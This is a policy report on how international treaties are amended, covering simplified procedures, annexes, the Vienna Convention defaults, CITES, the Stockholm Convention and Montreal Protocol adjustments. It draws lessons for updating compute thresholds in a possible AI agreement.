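# Simplified amendment procedures and technical bodies for updating international agreements, and their use for AI

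## Why treaties are slow to change and what a simplified procedure replaces

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and as a rule it binds only the states that have consented to it. An amendment, or formal change to the treaty, normally binds only the states that ratify it, and a government often needs its parliament's approval before it can ratify. Some treaties have a simplified amendment procedure, a rule that lets specified terms, such as a numerical limit or a list of chemicals, change without ratification by each state. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances and the Chemical Weapons Convention both have one, and some treaties treat a state's silence as consent. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty states coordinate their export controls, is not a treaty, so its members can update its lists without amending one.

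Simplified amendment procedures and technical bodies matter for AI because an AI agreement would probably have to set limits on a technology that changes noticeably within a year. Whether simplified procedures could help depends first on which steps of the ordinary amendment process they remove.

### One amendment, stage by stage

Convention 108 is a data protection treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1981. The Council is an organisation of European states separate from the European Union. By the late 2000s the treaty's parties wanted to update it for the internet. The work began in September 2009, according to Comte (2017), *Draft Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*, a report to the Council's Parliamentary Assembly. A committee of the parties agreed on proposals in November 2012 and formally submitted them to the Committee of Ministers,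 where the member governments sit.

Negotiation took the next five and a half years. A committee of government experts completed a text in December 2014. After the EU had settled its own data protection law, a second committee took up the outstanding issues and finished in June 2016. According to Comte, its draft differed very little from the one of 2012. The Committee of Ministers then spent almost two more years on the remaining issues, including the EU's voting rights and how the change would enter into force. The protocol was adopted, which fixed its text, on 18 May 2018 (Council of Europe, *Explanatory Report to the Protocol amending the Convention*, 2018). It opened for signature that October, and 21 parties signed on the first day (Council of Europe, *Opening for signature of the protocol amending the Convention 108*, 2018).

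Where a treaty calls for ratification, a signature does not yet bind a state to its terms. The signatory only has to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification tends to involve two steps. The state approves the treaty at home, as its constitution requires, and then tells the other states that it consents to be bound. These steps can be weeks apart. *Protocol amending Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (2026), from Moldova's data protection authority (NCPDP), dates the national law to 20 March 2026. Moldova took the international step on 15 May.

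Moldova was the 34th state to ratify Convention 108+. Entry into force, when an adopted change becomes binding, requires at least 38 ratifications, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The update lag, the time from formal proposal to binding effect, had therefore passed thirteen years by May 2026 and was still growing.

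This was a rewrite of a whole treaty, timed to fit a parallel EU reform, and changing one number should take less time. But getting from proposal to adoption took five and a half years, and ratification had then taken more than seven and a half years by that May. A procedure that only removed ratification would not have shortened the time from proposal to adoption.

The negotiators considered a simplified procedure in the experts' draft, under which the amendment would enter into force two years after it opened for signature unless a party objected. Some governments refused because this would bypass parliaments' power over treaties. Comte, a member of parliament, tended to agree but warned that ratification by all 51 parties could take ten years. Comte had in mind Protocol 14 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which a single state had held up for almost four years. The final text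 of the modernised convention keeps a narrow version of the procedure for future amendments. According to the Council of Europe, the Committee of Ministers may decide unanimously that an amendment will take effect after three years if no party objects, and the drafters meant this for minor and technical changes.

### The default rules, and how they split a treaty

If a treaty has no amendment rule of its own, states follow the United Nations' 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which covers how treaties are made, changed and ended. Under Article 39, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement, and that agreement goes through the same steps as a new treaty. All the states drawing up the amendment must consent to its text, unless they meet at an international conference, where two-thirds of those present and voting must consent. The amendment enters into force once all the negotiating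 states have consented to be bound, unless they agree otherwise.

Article 40 adds protections for treaties with many parties. Anyone proposing to amend such a treaty for all its parties must notify every contracting state, and each state has a right to take part in deciding what to do about the proposal and in negotiating any amendment. The fourth paragraph causes the difficulty, because an amendment does not bind an existing party that does not join it, and the old text still applies between that party and the rest.

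Suppose a treaty caps some activity at 100 units and an amendment lowers the cap to 50. States A and B accept the amendment, but C does not. The cap of 50 now applies between A and B, while the cap of 100 still applies between C and each of them. If D joins later without stating a preference, it is bound by the cap of 50 toward A and B and the cap of 100 toward C. The International Law Commission, which drafted these rules, expected this. Its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966) describes partial ratification as very common in practice and refers to "two categories of parties" to the same treaty.

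The result is untidy but workable for rules that apply between pairs of states, such as extradition. It works less well for a cap on something that affects everyone. If A and B have agreed to stay under 50 and C has not, A must keep its promise to B whatever C does, so C benefits from the others' restraint without having to stay under 50 itself.

Article 41 lets a smaller group of parties change the treaty among themselves if the treaty allows it. If the treaty neither allows nor forbids the change, the change must not affect the other parties' rights or obligations or undercut the treaty's purpose. The International Law Commission gave the example of a side agreement that modifies the substantive provisions of a disarmament treaty, which would fail this test. Two rivals therefore could not relax an arms limit between themselves. A side agreement to stricter limits would probably pass, but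 it would bind only those two.

Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies only where a treaty does not provide otherwise, so treaties can set their own simplified amendment procedures. Some already did when the International Law Commission drafted the article. Under the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, once two-thirds of a conference adopted an amendment, it would bind every party except those that declared they did not accept it.

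### Why numbers and lists go into annexes

The *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (CITES, 1973; Centre for International Law text) has both an ordinary amendment procedure and a simplified one. Its articles set out what parties must do about trade in listed species, and its appendices list the species. Under Article XVII, an amendment to the articles needs a two-thirds vote and then acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and it binds only those that accept it. Under Article XV, an amendment to the two main appendices needs only the two-thirds vote. It enters into force 90 days after the meeting for every party that has not made a reservation.

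Amending the articles of CITES is much slower. In April 1983, the parties adopted an amendment in Gaborone, Botswana, to let regional organisations of states join. It entered into force on 29 November 2013, after Costa Rica supplied the last of the 54 acceptances it needed. The secretariat's notice, *Entry into force of the amendment to Article XXI* (2013), lists 81 parties that had not accepted it, among them Japan, Russia and the United States. An earlier amendment to the articles, adopted in 1979, took nearly eight years to enter into force.

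The species lists change faster. A party must submit a proposal at least 150 days before the meeting. According to the UK government's *Amendments to the Appendices* (2024), the 2022 meeting in Panama ran from 14 to 25 November, and its changes to the lists were in force on 23 February 2023. For a proposal submitted on the last permissible day, the update lag was a little over eight months. Part of the difference is due to motive, since few governments can have felt much urgency about a clause on who may join. But a lack of urgency could not have delayed the lists in the same way, because changes to them did not need ratification.

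An annex (some treaties call it a schedule or an appendix) lets a state consent once, in advance, to a way of changing the details. In the early 1980s the United Nations asked governments and international organisations whether treaties should do this more often. Australia was in favour, saying that drafters could isolate the details likely to need frequent change, and that giving a body the power to change them would avoid slow approval procedures at home. It added that the body's power needed clear limits and that minorities needed protection. The secretariat of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development called simplified amendment "virtually indispensable" for technical treaties.

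Others were wary of simplified amendment procedures. Mexico wanted them to remain an exception, used only for technical annexes. Spain complained that states were already abusing them by setting short deadlines for tacit agreement and proposing new amendments before earlier ones were in force. It warned that governments could lose track of their obligations as a result. The Council of Europe would accept simplified procedures only for minor amendments that did not substantially change the original commitments.

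That last condition is hard to apply to a treaty whose main purpose is to set a number. Halving a cap changes what the parties committed to, even though the cap looks like a technical detail and fits easily into an annex. Most of the disagreement over simplified procedures is about whether a given term is a detail of the agreement or its central commitment.

### Binding treaties and political arrangements

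States can also avoid ratification by making an agreement that is not a treaty. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so even a "memorandum of understanding" can be a treaty. The test is roughly whether the states meant to create legal obligations. If they did, each state must perform them in good faith and may not use its national law as an excuse for failing to.

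In a political arrangement, governments promise one another to act but do not take on a legal duty to do so. Each carries out the promise through its own laws and regulations. Officials can revise the common text as soon as they agree on it, without asking any parliament to ratify it. But the revised text does not bind an exporter or a laboratory until its government has changed its own rules, so the delay comes from national regulation rather than ratification. A government that delays or declines to make the change has not broken international law.

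The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is already a binding treaty on AI. The European Union ratified it in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The convention sets out general duties, which go out of date more slowly than numbers do.

### Who decides: pooling and delegation

A state that accepts a simplified procedure gives up some control over its future obligations. This loss of control is the procedure's sovereignty cost, and its size depends a good deal on who decides on amendments.

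Pooling means that states decide together under a rule that removes the individual veto. For example, every CITES party may vote on the treaty's species lists, and two-thirds of those voting for or against can adopt a listing over the objections of the rest. The treaty limits what each state gives up by allowing it to opt out, or exempt itself from a change that binds the others. A party has 90 days to make a reservation, and the others then treat it as a non-party for trade in that species.

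Delegation means that states hand a decision to a body that does not include all of them. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, for example, adopted the 2018 amendment to Convention 108. Only Council members sit on the committee, so Uruguay, which is a party to the convention but not a Council member, had no vote on the final text. Uruguay could still refuse to ratify the amendment, so it had delegated only adoption. It would have given up far more sovereignty if the committee could also have made the amendment binding. States can also delegate to bodies not made up of governments, such as a panel of experts or a secretariat.

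### What goes out of date in an AI agreement

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, until it performs well on a vast body of examples. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is a limit in that unit, such as 10^25 FLOP, and a rule might forbid training runs above it or require developers to report them. Training compute is a useful measure because developers can estimate it before training begins, from the number of chips and how long they will run, but it is only a proxy for what the model can do. Researchers keep finding better training methods and data, which increase algorithmic efficiency, meaning that the same compute produces more capability. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, or let it calculate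 for longer when it answers, and a threshold on training compute may miss some or all of the resulting gains.

A fixed cap becomes looser each year as efficiency improves. If the cap is *C* operations and efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a developer at the cap can build what would have taken *C* × *g*^*t* operations when the agreement was signed. To hold capability at the level the negotiators set, the parties would have to lower the cap to *C* / *g*^*t*. If efficiency doubled every year (a round number for illustration), a cap of 10^25 FLOP would after three years permit a model that once needed 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the parties would have to lower the cap to 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP.

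The compute cap may not loosen equally for every state. Companies keep many of their training methods secret, so one state's developers may get several times as much out of the permitted compute as a rival's. The leading state then has a reason to keep the cap where it is, and the default rules let it do so by declining to ratify a lower one. Rivals that expect this have little reason to ratify first, because the lower cap would bind them but not the leader. They may also doubt the value of signing the original agreement if they expect its limits to shift in another state's favour with no practical way to correct them.

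## The parts of an amendment rule and how often each kind is used

An amendment rule sets out who must agree to adopt a change, what brings it into force, and which parties it binds. Adoption can require the agreement of all parties or only a large majority, such as two-thirds or three-quarters, counted among all parties or only those present and voting. The adopted change can enter into force once all parties have ratified it, once a fixed share of them have, or once a deadline has passed without enough objections. It can bind only the parties that accept it, all parties except those that object, or all parties. Under some treaties, a party that does not accept a change loses its membership.

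In *Treaty amendment procedures*, Bélanger and Morin (2023) classified the amendment rules of environmental treaties by these three decisions. They also counted silence on a point as an option, since the Vienna Convention's defaults then apply. Of the 124 possible combinations, they found 52 in actual treaties.

The 52 were grouped into four families, according to whether a rule is veto or majority and whether it is soft or hard. A veto rule lets any one state block a change for everyone, and a majority rule does not. A soft rule lets a state stay outside a change that goes ahead for the others. Under a hard rule, a change applies to all the remaining parties or to none.

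### A real clause from each family

The eight Arctic states can amend their agreement on responding to oil spills at sea only if all of them consent in writing, so each state has a veto. An amendment takes effect 120 days after the last state reports that it has completed its domestic procedures, so one slow government can delay it for all eight. In return, all eight always have the same obligations. If some of them want stricter rules than the rest will accept, they have to make a separate agreement.

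The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, which covers the sharing of seeds and other crop material, has a soft veto. Its parties adopt amendments by consensus of those present at a session of its governing body. An amendment enters into force after two-thirds of the parties have ratified it, and it binds only those that have. A government that dislikes a proposal can therefore join the consensus, avoid the embarrassment of blocking it, and never ratify. Bélanger and Morin call this making "empty promises".

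The United Nations climate convention of 1992 and the Paris Agreement use a soft majority rule. The parties must first try for consensus, but if that fails, a three-quarters majority can adopt an amendment. The amendment enters into force after three-quarters of the parties have accepted it, and only for parties that accept it. A state can therefore be outvoted on the treaty's text without being bound by the change.

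The CITES rule for species lists also fits the soft majority family because, like the climate amendment rule, it lets a majority adopt a change and a single state refuse it. But a new CITES listing binds a government that does nothing, while a new climate amendment does not. That difference probably matters more for the update lag than anything the two rules have in common.

The International Tropical Timber Agreement has a complicated hard majority rule. Its members belong to either a producer group or a consumer group, and each group holds 1,000 votes, divided among its members partly by market share. Adopting an amendment requires two-thirds of the votes cast by producers and 60% of those cast by consumers, and at least half the members of each group must vote for it. Two-thirds of the members in each group, holding 75% of that group's votes, must then accept the amendment. After that,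 the remaining members have 90 days to accept it. Those that don't are not bound by the amendment, but they cease to be parties to the agreement.

Only 16 of the procedures in the survey could bind a dissenting state that stays in the treaty. Most of these cover minor matters or protect the states with the most at stake. Under the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, for example, an amendment can bind a party that neither voted for nor accepted it, but each of the original parties (the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom) has a veto. However, the African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaty and the Abidjan Convention, on the coastal waters of West and Central Africa, would let a majority impose substantial new obligations. According to Bélanger and Morin, the parties had never amended either one.

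### How common each family is

The survey covers 691 environmental agreements among three or more states, signed between 1857 and 2015. Of these, 335 have provisions on amendment. Those 335 agreements contain 491 amendment procedures, because many treaties have one rule for the main text and another for the annexes. The share of new agreements with such provisions was roughly a third until the end of the 1960s and had risen to almost 70% by the early 2000s.

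The table gives each family's share of the 491 procedures. It also gives the average number of amendments up to 2015 and the median number of parties for the treaties that use each family.

| Family | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty | Median number of parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | about 34% | 0.87 | 8 |
| Soft veto | 20% | 0.62 | 13 |
| Soft majority | 39% | 2.75 | 38 |
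| Hard majority | 6% | 1.40 | 30 |

More than half of the procedures give every party a veto, so writing an amendment rule into a treaty often does little to make amendment easier. But vetoes are concentrated in treaties with few parties, where unanimous agreement is easier to reach, and majority rules are more common in treaties with many parties.

Procedures for amending annexes also tend to use majority rule. Of the 163 that apply only to annexes, 53% are soft majority. Bélanger and Morin find this logical because a treaty can function more easily when parties follow different quotas or technical standards than when they are divided over its basic obligations and institutions.

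Researchers found that states have been writing more amendment rules, but not more permissive ones. The median signing year is 1993 or 1994 for every family of rules.

### Why the averages do not show that the rule causes the amendments

Treaties with a soft majority rule had about three times as many amendments as those with a hard veto (2.75 against 0.87), but removing the veto would not necessarily triple the rate of change.

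But negotiators choose the rule with some idea of what they will need. If they expect to keep adding species or chemicals to a list, they have good reason to put it in an annex with an easy procedure, while negotiators who expect to leave the text alone have little reason to give up a veto. The treaty with the list would probably be amended more often even if both treaties had the same rule. The choice may also depend on who is negotiating. Laurens (2024) sets out the hypotheses that like-minded countries may want an adaptable treaty as a springboard for further cooperation and that countries that differ may want one as a safeguard.

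Ease of amendment alone does not easily explain how often the surveyed treaties were amended. Treaties with no amendment provision averaged 0.10 amendments, and those with a hard veto averaged 0.87. The treaties with a hard veto were no easier to amend, because a hard veto is at least as strict as the Vienna Convention's defaults. A more likely reason for the gap is that states write an amendment clause when they expect to use it. Treaties with a soft veto also had fewer amendments than those with a hard veto, even though their amendments do not need every party to ratify.

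A few treaties may account for much of each average. Treaties with an amendment provision averaged 1.42 amendments, but the ones amended at least once averaged 5.58. This means the parties had ever amended only about a quarter of them (1.42 divided by 5.58). The same calculation gives about 4% for treaties without a provision. The averages also appear to count all of a treaty's amendments, whichever procedure produced them, so a treaty with a veto for its articles and a majority rule for its annexes does not fit clearly into either family.

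The number of parties might explain some of the differences, but the treaties' ages probably do not, since the median signing years are so close.

### Great powers and the veto

Agreements that include the United States or Russia use hard vetoes more often than others, and hard majority rules less often. Bélanger and Morin also found that treaties among parties with economies of very unequal size were more likely to have no amendment provision, and that when they did have one, it was more likely to be a hard veto. Their explanation is that a powerful state can get much of what it wants by negotiating again, and would lose that advantage under a rule that lets others change the treaty without its consent.

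The agreements China has joined lean towards soft majority rules, unlike those of the other major powers but like those of Mexico, Peru and Senegal. Bélanger and Morin attribute this partly to the kind of treaty China signs. China had signed 90 of the agreements, against an average of 174 for the states they compared, and its agreements had 102 members on average, against 67 for the others. It seems to avoid small agreements, where vetoes are most common, so the figures are weak evidence that it likes majority rule. The results for the United States and Russia may also partly reflect the small agreements they have joined.

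An AI agreement might well begin with a few states of very unequal power, including the United States and China. The survey suggests such a group would tend to choose a veto. Environmental treaties are an imperfect guide to AI agreements, but states have, if anything, more reason to keep control when military power is at stake.

### How opting out splits a treaty

Soft rules can split a treaty so that different parties are bound by different versions, as the Vienna Convention's defaults do. One way to measure the split is to treat the treaty as a set of commitments between pairs of states. A treaty with *n* parties has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a treaty with six parties has 15.

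If one of the six parties opts out of an adopted amendment, the old text still applies between that state and each of the other five, which leaves 5 pairs under the old text and 10 under the new. If two states opt out, the old text still applies between them, and between each of them and the four states that accepted the amendment. That makes 9 pairs under the old text and 6 under the new, so a third of the parties have kept the old text in force for most pairs.

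For a limit on pollution or on AI training, the number of pairs matters less than the outsiders' share of the activity, so one large producer outside the new limit may matter more than a dozen small states.

### New chemicals under the Stockholm Convention

The 2001 Stockholm Convention restricts persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that break down slowly and build up in living things. It began with 12 substances, and since 2009 its parties have repeatedly added more. The United Nations' *Entry into Force of Amendments to Annex A* (2025) describes the procedure. After the parties' conference adopts a listing, the UN Secretary-General notifies the parties, and each has one year to object. The listing then binds every party that has not objected. But when a state joins the convention, it may declare that new listings will bind it only if it ratifies them.

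As of March 2026, 18 of the 186 parties had such a declaration, according to the United Nations' *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, the official record of the treaty's status. They include Australia, Canada, China, India, Russia and South Korea. A new listing applies to a party that stays silent, unless that party is one of these 18.

The convention therefore allows a comparison that the survey does not, because the same amendments went to states under both rules. Its first new listings, adopted in 2009, took effect for most parties in August 2010. Among the parties that had to object to stay out, only New Zealand did so, and it withdrew its objection in 2016. The states that had to ratify were much slower:

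- Canada accepted the listings in January 2011, less than five months after they took effect for most parties.
- China accepted them in December 2013.
- Russia accepted four of the nine decisions in December 2016.
- India accepted five of the nine in December 2020.
- Bangladesh accepted them in November 2022.

The United Nations lists no acceptance of the 2009 decisions for five of the 18, although one of these, Uzbekistan, joined the convention only in 2019. Another, Australia, has also accepted none of the later listings.

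States chose which rule would apply to them, and hesitant ones were probably more likely to insist on ratifying, so this comparison still does not isolate the effect of the rule. But hesitation alone does not easily explain delays of three to twelve years. Many governments probably had no strong view on a given chemical and had not acted on it. A listing binds such a government after a year if silence counts as acceptance, but if the government must ratify, it can stay outside indefinitely without ever deciding to.

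China's record also qualifies the survey's finding about it. The Stockholm Convention counts towards the soft majority family because the parties can vote if consensus fails and each one can stay out, but China's declaration leaves China in full control of its own obligations. In March 2023 China accepted the listings adopted in 2015 and 2017, but by March 2026 it had not accepted any later ones.

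Objections have mostly served to extend the deadline. In November 2014 the European Union objected to the listing of HBCDD, a flame retardant, two days before the listing was due to take effect. The EU said that its own legislation temporarily conflicted with the listing and that it would comply from 21 August 2015. Two days before that date it asked for more time, and it withdrew the objection in April 2016. Japan objected in 2020 to the listing of PFOA, an industrial chemical, and withdrew its objection in February 2025. Parties have now withdrawn every objection to a listing adopted by 2019. If this continues, most splits that begin with an objection will close, but some will take years.

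More parties have objected recently. In May 2023 the conference listed methoxychlor, Dechlorane Plus and UV-328. Only the United Kingdom objected to methoxychlor, while the United Kingdom, Singapore and Thailand objected to Dechlorane Plus. Those three, Ethiopia, the EU and Norway objected to UV-328. These six and the 18 states that must ratify were outside the UV-328 listing when it took effect on 26 February 2025. They made up 13% of the parties, but 24% of the pairs of parties included at least one of them. These figures understate the effect of the EU's objection because they count the EU as one party, although its chemicals law applies in all 27 member states. South Korea has since accepted the 2023 listings, according to the United Nations (2026), and they have bound it since 28 July 2026, seventeen months after they took effect for most parties.

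The 2023 listings became binding more than 21 months after adoption, even for the parties that never objected. The objection period accounts for a year of that. Most of the rest passed before the Secretary-General sent the notification that starts the period.

The newest listings are following a similar timetable. The conference adopted them in spring 2025. The United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025), which notified the parties, is dated 16 December of that year, so parties can object until 16 December 2026. One of the listings covers medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals. Parties that register for its exemptions may keep using the chemicals in some metalworking fluids until 2036 and in certain spare parts until as late as 2041. Two parties that accept the same listing can therefore have different obligations for more than a decade.

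## The Montreal Protocol: tightening limits by a binding vote

Changes to the limits on substances already listed in the Montreal Protocol, called adjustments, bind every party, even those that vote against them, and no state has to ratify them. Under the Stockholm Convention, by contrast, a government can object to a new listing and avoid being bound by it. States concluded the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to cut the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry then used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams.

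### The procedure in Article 2(9)

The rule is in Article 2, paragraph 9. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) shows the paragraph's original wording beside the later changes.

Expert panels first assess the science and the available technology, and the parties may change a limit only on the basis of these assessments. The secretariat must send any proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. At the meeting, the parties "shall make every effort to reach agreement by consensus". They may vote only if those efforts fail. To pass, the proposal must then win two-thirds of the parties present and voting and meet a second condition, which has changed over time. The depositary (the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records) then notifies all parties. The adjustment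 enters into force six months after that notice unless the parties have chosen another date.

The depositary can take about two months to notify the parties of an adjustment. The parties adopted a set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and the depositary sent the notice on 5 February 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995). Most of the changes became binding "for all Parties" on 5 August 1996, eight months after adoption.

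Adjustments can change the amount and timing of a limit and how the parties measure it. The Protocol gives each chemical a weight, its ozone-depleting potential, and a limit applies to tonnes multiplied by that weight. In 1995 the parties lowered the weight of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6, so 100 tonnes counted as 60 units instead of 70. An AI agreement could similarly multiply training compute by a weight to get a measure closer to capability, and the parties could raise the weight as algorithms improve.

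The duty to comply arises under international law, which does not determine whether a national court would enforce it. United States judges have considered that question for other decisions of the parties. A published copy of the United Nations' notice of the 1997 adjustments is headed "not in force for the United States", although the notice makes no exception for any party. The heading may refer to an amendment announced in the same notice, which, unlike the adjustments, needed ratification.

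### Who can block a vote

Under the 1987 text, an adjustment needed a two-thirds majority, and the parties voting for it had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled substances (production plus imports minus exports). States with more than half of the consumption could therefore block an adjustment, however few they were, while a poor country that used little had one vote and almost no effect on whether the consumption requirement was met.

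The parties replaced the consumption test in 1990. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment* (1990), the two-thirds in favor must include majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. These developing countries, called "Article 5 parties", consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the substances on the original list.

Of the 54 parties represented at the London meeting, about 30 were industrialised and about 24 were developing countries. If all had voted under the old rule, the industrialised parties would have needed only six developing countries to reach the two-thirds majority of 36 and impose an adjustment on the rest. Under the new rule they would have needed 13. The old rule's consumption test would hardly have hindered them, since they were the main users.

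Developing countries now make up more than two-thirds of the parties and could win the overall count on their own. The rule that protected them in 1990 now mainly protects the industrialised minority, because half of that minority can block an adjustment. An AI agreement that weighted votes by computing power would bring back the older kind of protection and would probably give the United States a veto.

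### The adjustments so far

The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings, most recently in 2018, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. The table gives the main changes. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are substitutes for CFCs that damage the ozone layer less, and halons are chemicals used to fight fires.

| Adopted | Binding from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
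| London, 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | CFCs and halons: zero by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 25 November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | Halons: zero from 1994. CFCs and two solvents: zero from 1996 |
| Vienna, 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 (methyl bromide annex: 1 January 1997) | Methyl bromide: zero by 2010. Lower cap on HCFCs, and schedules for developing countries |
| Montreal, 17 September 1997 | 5 June 1998 | Methyl bromide: zero by 2005, or 2015 in developing countries |
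| Beijing, 3 December 1999 | 2000 | Industrialised countries' production of CFCs to supply developing countries: zero by 2010 |
| Montreal, September 2007 | 2008 | Faster phase-out of HCFCs |
| Quito, 9 November 2018 | 21 June 2019 | New exemptions for HCFCs |

The five sets with exact dates became binding seven to ten months after adoption. A proposal must also circulate for six months before the meeting, so the update lag was at least 13 to 16 months.

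The limit on CFCs changed the most. The 1987 agreement required industrialised countries to halve their CFC consumption from 1986 levels by 1998, according to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, a US government history. Under the original text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, this cut would apply automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, with two-thirds of the consumption, voted otherwise.

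The London adjustments brought the 50-unit limit forward to 1995 and added a limit of 15 units from 1997 and zero from 2000. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) also includes a promise to review the schedule in 1992. At that review, in Copenhagen, the parties set limits of 25 units from 1994 and zero from 1996. From 1996 to 1999, the London schedule would have allowed the country 95 units (50, then 15 in each of three years). The Copenhagen schedule allowed none, except for uses the parties agreed were essential. Producers could also make a limited amount for developing countries, which had ten more years to meet the London schedule.

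Adjustments can also loosen limits. The most recent set, in the Canada Treaty Series' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2023), allows small amounts of HCFCs for servicing old fire-fighting equipment, making rocket engines and treating burns. The parties had found that a near-total ban, itself imposed by adjustment, did not provide for these uses.

### Whether the parties have ever voted

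The parties appear never to have voted on an adjustment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that they adopted the London adjustments by consensus. In 2007 all 191 parties reached consensus on the faster phase-out of HCFCs, according to *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*. The texts of the other adjustments mention no vote.

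To reach consensus in London, the states that wanted to phase out CFCs faster accepted the year 2000 without forcing a vote. Thirteen governments, including those of Australia, Canada and West Germany, declared that they would end production and use of CFCs by 1997 at the latest. The European Commission joined them and said it had "reluctantly accepted" a schedule that did not protect the ozone layer well enough. One group of observers estimated that the world would produce about 5.5 million tonnes of CFCs before the phase-out under the UN Environment Programme director's proposals, but only about 2 million under the European Community's. Two and a half years later, every party agreed to 1996, a year earlier than the thirteen governments had asked for.

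The possibility of a vote may have helped, because a government that expects to lose has a reason to compromise. The lack of votes does not rule this out, since such an effect would leave little trace in the minutes. But there is better evidence that many governments had already acted before they agreed to tighter limits. Many industrialised countries told the London meeting that their national programmes were well ahead of the Protocol's schedule. In 2007, EFCTC, a European industry body, expected the new HCFC limits to have little effect in the European Union, whose own law was already stricter.

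The binding vote is therefore a largely untested precedent for AI. No major power has had to obey an adjustment it voted against, so we can't tell from the record whether one would.

### New substances need an amendment

Article 2(9) covers only substances that the Protocol already controls. To add a substance, the parties must adopt an amendment, which each state then has to ratify. The 1987 text also provided that a decision to add a substance would become effective once two-thirds of the parties present and voting had accepted it. The parties deleted that sentence in London, in the same amendment that changed the voting test.

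The parties have often adopted adjustments and an amendment at the same meeting, which makes the two procedures easy to compare. The London adjustments became binding in March 1991. The London Amendment, which added more CFCs and two solvents, entered into force 17 months later, and only 65 parties had ratified it by the end of July 1993. In Beijing in December 1999, the parties adopted an amendment to control one more chemical, bromochloromethane. According to ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1999), it entered into force on 25 February 2002, more than two years after adoption. The adjustments from the same meeting took effect in 2000. Between 1991 and 2025, most meetings of the parties adopted a decision on which states had ratified the amendments, a follow-up that adjustments don't need.

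Once an amendment adds a chemical to the Protocol, the parties can tighten the limits on it quickly. The Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 brought methyl bromide under control (Global Atmosphere Division, *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol*, 1993). Adjustments then set a phase-out date of 2010 and, two years later, moved it to 2005.

The same boundary would cause trouble for an AI agreement. Lowering a compute threshold would resemble an adjustment. But if developers began to get most of their gains from something the agreement did not measure, such as the computing a model does when it answers, the parties would need an amendment, as the ozone negotiators did for a new chemical, unless they had defined the agreement's subject broadly at the start.

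### The Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) show how long the slower procedure can take. Industry adopted them to replace CFCs and HCFCs because they do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Kaur, Doniger and colleagues recall in *10 Years After Kigali* (2026) that the environmental group NRDC was among the first to propose controlling HFCs under the Protocol, in 2008. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), the negotiations took seven years and ended in Kigali on 15 October 2016. The amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019. By October 2026, 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, and the other 23 still had no obligation to limit HFCs.

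The HCFC adjustment of September 2007 required developing countries to freeze their consumption in 2013 instead of 2016, and from 2030 it allowed them only a small amount for servicing old equipment. These substantial new duties became binding on every party within about a year of adoption.

Ratification accounts for only part of the gap between the two. The Kigali Amendment took seven years to negotiate and, once adopted, a little over two years to enter into force. Much of that negotiation would have been necessary under any procedure. The parties had to settle whether an ozone treaty should cover gases that do not deplete ozone, and they ended up with several timetables, under which most industrialised countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036, most developing countries by 80% by 2045, and a second group of developing countries by 85% by 2047. Meanwhile, HFC consumption was growing by 10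 to 15% a year in 2016, fast enough to double in five to seven years.

The next change could be faster, because HFCs are now on the list and the parties can tighten HFC limits by adjustment too. A state that has not ratified the amendment, however, has no HFC limit to tighten. The *Kigali Amendment* (UK government text, 2024) also extends Article 2(9) so that the parties can adjust the global warming potentials, the weights that measure how strongly each gas heats the climate.

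### Why the Protocol worked, and what AI has in common with it

The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. A quick procedure for changing limits cannot be the only reason, since governments also had to want lower limits and be able to meet them. People usually point to four other reasons.

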